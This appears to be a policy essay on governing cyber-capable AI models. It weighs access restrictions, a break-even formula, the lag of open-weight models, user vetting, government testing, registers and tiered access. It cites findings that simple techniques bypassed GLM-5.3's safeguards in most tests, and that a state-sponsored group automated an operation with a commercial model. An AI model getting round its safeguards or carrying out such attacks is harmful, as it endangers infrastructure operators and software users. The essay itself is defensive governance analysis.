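A register does not by itself stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. On 14 August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would have access in the meantime. Governments had a clearer warning than most register entries would give them before the weights were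 public, but Z.ai then published the weights anyway. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and check their findings.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes the general problem as a gap between discovering a risk and acting on it. The gap is partly legal in the United States, where neither the government's AI testing centre nor the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls has a mandate to make developers report AI incidents, or to take enforcement action when they do.

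### What a broad limit can and cannot do

A broad limit on access works even against dangers that nobody has identified. Officials don't need to know which customer is planning an attack, or which prompt gets past the safeguards, because someone without access can't use the model. The limit can take effect within hours, as the June export controls did, and the government or developer that imposed it can lift it.

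Limiting access can also buy time. Fasano and colleagues argue that Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of about five months before GLM-5.3 arrived, but it is unclear whether that was long enough. In October Anthropic (2026) said it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and started a new programme to help operators of critical infrastructure and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

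A public security fix can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

The main drawback of a broad limit is that it shuts out people who would have used the model well. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to those chosen by a few closed-model companies. Z.ai had a product to promote, but small teams are in fact less likely than Apple or Microsoft to be chosen as launch partners.

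A broad limit on access also gives foreign customers a reason to choose open Chinese models. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. RUSI also points out that being named a trusted partner may be commercially valuable. If so, companies have a reason to please whoever awards that status.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule puts the gains and losses in the same units. A restriction lasting *T* days is worthwhile if

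Δp × H > B × T

where Δp is how far the restriction lowers the probability of a serious harm, H is the cost of that harm, and B is the benefit that people lose each day. The restriction breaks even when T = Δp × H ÷ B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that restricting a model costs $5 million a day and lowers the chance of a major cyberattack by 1 percentage point. If the attack would cause $1 billion of damage, the restriction prevents an average of $10 million in damage, which equals the cost of 2 days of restriction. If the attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the restriction prevents an average of $1 billion in damage, which equals the cost of 200 days. A register that cost a developer $1 million a year would cost as much each year as about five hours of the restriction.

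The rule counts the fall in probability as a single gain, which suits a restriction that gives a developer time to repair a safeguard. Some restrictions only keep attackers out while in force, so each day brings a small gain. Such a restriction is worthwhile, whatever its length, as long as each day's fall in probability, times the harm, exceeds that day's loss. With a $100 billion harm and a $5 million daily loss, each day would have to lower the probability by more than 0.005 percentage points.

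The rule leaves out who bears the loss. A foreign business might lose a product it depends on, while the benefit goes to an American power company that never learns it would have been a target. The foreign business had no say in this exchange, even if adding up the dollars makes it look fair.

It also has no separate term for substitutes. If four out of five would-be attackers could do the same damage with another model, the restriction lowers the probability by only 0.2 percentage points, and the break-even time for the $100 billion harm drops from 200 days to 40. If defenders lose a tool that attackers can replace, the restriction could even make an attack more likely.

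Every input is also uncertain. If officials can only estimate that the probability falls by between 0.1 and 3 percentage points, the break-even time for the larger harm ranges from 20 to 600 days. The size of the harm is just as hard to estimate. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views after "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws. He noted that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, but thought this looked like the system working. The number of flaws disclosed does not measure how much damage attackers did, or how much of it they could have done without AI.

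The rule is still useful for spotting weak arguments. With the $1 billion harm, even a fall of 3 points justifies only 6 days of restriction at this daily cost. So anyone who wants to keep a popular model off the market for months has to argue that the possible harm is enormous or that the restriction costs much less than it seems to.

### Do attackers have a substitute?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some of which normally require deep knowledge of cybersecurity. In the other, they attacked simulated company networks, and one of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then looked for the closed model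 that had performed about as well as the open-weight one and compared their release dates.

Other researchers have made similar comparisons. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general ability. The newest, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026), used three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

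| Comparison | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, December, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release of Mythos 5 to the publication of Kimi's weights |

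The gap in hacking ability was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it has narrowed, though AISI thinks it has been roughly stable since July. In the example with the $100 billion harm, a restriction could in theory pay for itself for up to 200 days. But with a five-month gap, it would stop doing much good after about 150 days because attackers could then download a comparable model.

They could also afford to run it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need a jailbreak.

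Open models are not yet as capable as the best closed ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular, although no open model had done better in Irregular's tests. CAISI, as the US testing centre was then called, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench in the summer. OpenAI reported 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two organisations may have run the test differently. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, and neither it nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest network.

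A limit on access to the newest closed models keeps some capabilities from attackers, but only for a few months per generation. The government that imposes the limit usually can't control substitute models. *Red Lines* (2026), a June report on Chinese AI and American security, counted at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights.

Substitutes may partly depend on the models they replace. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, since it may have learned mostly from answers about other subjects. If so, keeping dangerous answers out of a public model also slows its imitators. The accusation remains unproven, and any delay was short,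 because the next version of Kimi caught up with Mythos 5 within months.

Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. Substitutes therefore lower both sides of the break-even rule, because they make a restriction less useful against attackers and less burdensome for lawful users who can switch.

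Most of this evidence comes from cybersecurity, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its July results. There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web cites tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and refused none of the tasks that could serve both harmful and legitimate research.

### Can companies vet users at scale?

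Companies don't need to limit access broadly if they can reliably tell defenders from attackers. In April, Anthropic was able to choose the organisations for Project Glasswing because there were only about 50. OpenAI planned from the start to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

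OpenAI and Anthropic now take applications for access. OpenAI says thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations use Daybreak. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all three tiers of the company's programme for security teams include Mythos 5.1.

This is good evidence that a company can vet thousands of users, about as many as the Select Agent Program checks for work with dangerous pathogens. But it gives no reason to think anyone could vet the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable. Vetting therefore works better for particular capabilities that few people need than for a whole general-purpose model.

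When attackers are rare, even a good check can refuse far more honest applicants than malicious ones. In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 applicants, ten are malicious. A check that catches nine out of ten attackers and wrongly refuses 2% of honest applicants would stop nine attackers and admit one, but it would also refuse about 2,000 honest applicants. OpenAI's count of approved organisations does not show how many honest ones OpenAI refused, or whether it approved any malicious ones.

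Companies therefore also need to monitor what approved users do and keep safeguards on the models everyone else uses. RUSI describes a case from late 2025 in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Anthropic's public models now block most cyber work, which makes such operations harder.

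Permission to use a model may not be enough for the defenders who most need help. A small water company might pass every check and still have nobody who knows how to use the model. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical assistance, along with access to Daybreak and up to $1 million in free usage.

### Can regulators test models?

A regulator that can't test models must either trust developers or restrict models it doesn't understand. Governments can now avoid that choice by testing models themselves, at least in cybersecurity. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI reached the same result with its own short tasks. This agreement is encouraging because a restriction would be hard to defend if two competent governments tested a model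 and disagreed about what it could do.

The capacity to test models is spreading beyond the United States and the UK. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests of GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor.

All of these tests used open-weight models. Testers of closed models depend on the access that developers grant. RUSI says companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because the office is a regulator. It also says that outside evaluators should get "appropriate access" under the EU's Code of Practice, but that the Code doesn't define the term.

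Mehta proposes a measure of testing that takes access into account:

weighted testing hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Hours of testing are multiplied by scores for independence and access, each up to 1. Full access to the model's internals scores 1, permission to fine-tune scores 0.7, an API with raised usage limits scores 0.4, and an ordinary API scores 0.2. So 1,000 hours by fully independent testers would count as 1,000 with full access but only 200 through an ordinary API. The scores are placeholders, and a skilled tester may learn more in an hour than a poor one does in a week, but a regulator that reported only the raw hours would make weak testing look thorough.

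Timing is the remaining difficulty. A 22-day assessment would fit within the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, but not within the two weeks that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. CAISI published its findings on that model on 17 September, 34 days after Z.ai's warning. The weights were already public by then, so the findings' main use was to show defenders what to prepare for.

### Registration with emergency orders in reserve

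One way to combine the two approaches is to register every developer of a potentially dangerous model and restrict a model only in an emergency, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers. Regulating most models would then place very little burden on society, and officials could still act quickly when a model created an emergency.

The two parts would work better together if lawmakers designed the register with emergencies in mind. Besides names and addresses, an entry could record which versions of a model are running, which companies host them and which groups of users the developer can cut off separately. In June, Anthropic had to disconnect everyone because it could not identify foreign users fast enough. If an order could target the risky use and preserve 90% of the benefit, the daily loss in the example would fall from $5 million to $500,000. If that order stopped attackers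 as well as a full shutdown would, the break-even time for a $1 billion harm would rise from 2 days to 20.

Officials would still have to decide when to act. Mehta's proposal, which concerns models that companies use internally, would settle much of this in advance. Specialist groups would have plans ready for each kind of threat, and controls would tighten automatically if a test showed that a model had passed an agreed danger level. A rise in "effective compute-at-risk" would also trigger tighter controls. This measure is training compute multiplied by scores between 0 and 1 for the model's autonomy and its reach. If a company connected an internal model to many more systems, raising its reach score from 0.1 to 0.8, the measure would rise eightfold even though the model itself had not changed.

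This borrows from rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Triggers agreed in advance would give companies fair warning and leave officials less room for favouritism. The scores are the weak point, because nobody has much experience measuring autonomy or reach, and developers would have an incentive to understate both.

Emergency orders also come too late for open-weight models. A register could help with these only if developers had to give notice before publishing the weights. Thirty days' notice would have given CAISI enough time for its work on GLM-5.2 and left about a week to decide what to do. But an American notice rule would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer, and it would not help unless officials also had the power to delay publication.

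### Access tiers by user and capability

The other mixed design always restricts dangerous skills but sorts models and users into levels. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three levels in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Everyone, without giving a name; open weights are fine |
| 2 | Research and development | Mostly open at the lower end; registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises |
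| 3 | Frontier work | Vetted organisations with a suitable purpose; no public weights |

A regulator or a national AI institute would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest score would decide the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

A small model trained to design pathogens might score 1 for capability and 3 for its field, which would put it in tier 3. The method therefore covers specialised models that a compute threshold misses. It also covers some harmless ones, because Toh and Jain assign the top tier to any system intended for operational use in fields such as aviation or finance. A modest program for scheduling airline maintenance might face the same restrictions as a frontier model.

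The main advantage of registration over the access tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run would be public rules. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. A public body could answer all three questions, and a security researcher refused by one company would not have to start again with the next. However, a public body would be slower than a company, and it would need testers skilled enough to assign the scores.

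Toh and Jain accept that their system would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, and that some developers would publish their weights regardless. Such releases could quickly undermine a fixed boundary. For example, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public five months after the release of Mythos 5, a model that tier 3 would reserve for vetted organisations. Once attackers can download an equivalent, keeping the older model in tier 3 mainly inconveniences defenders. The regulator could avoid this by reviewing a restriction whenever its testers find an open model of similar ability, and moving the older model down a tier unless there was still a good reason not to.
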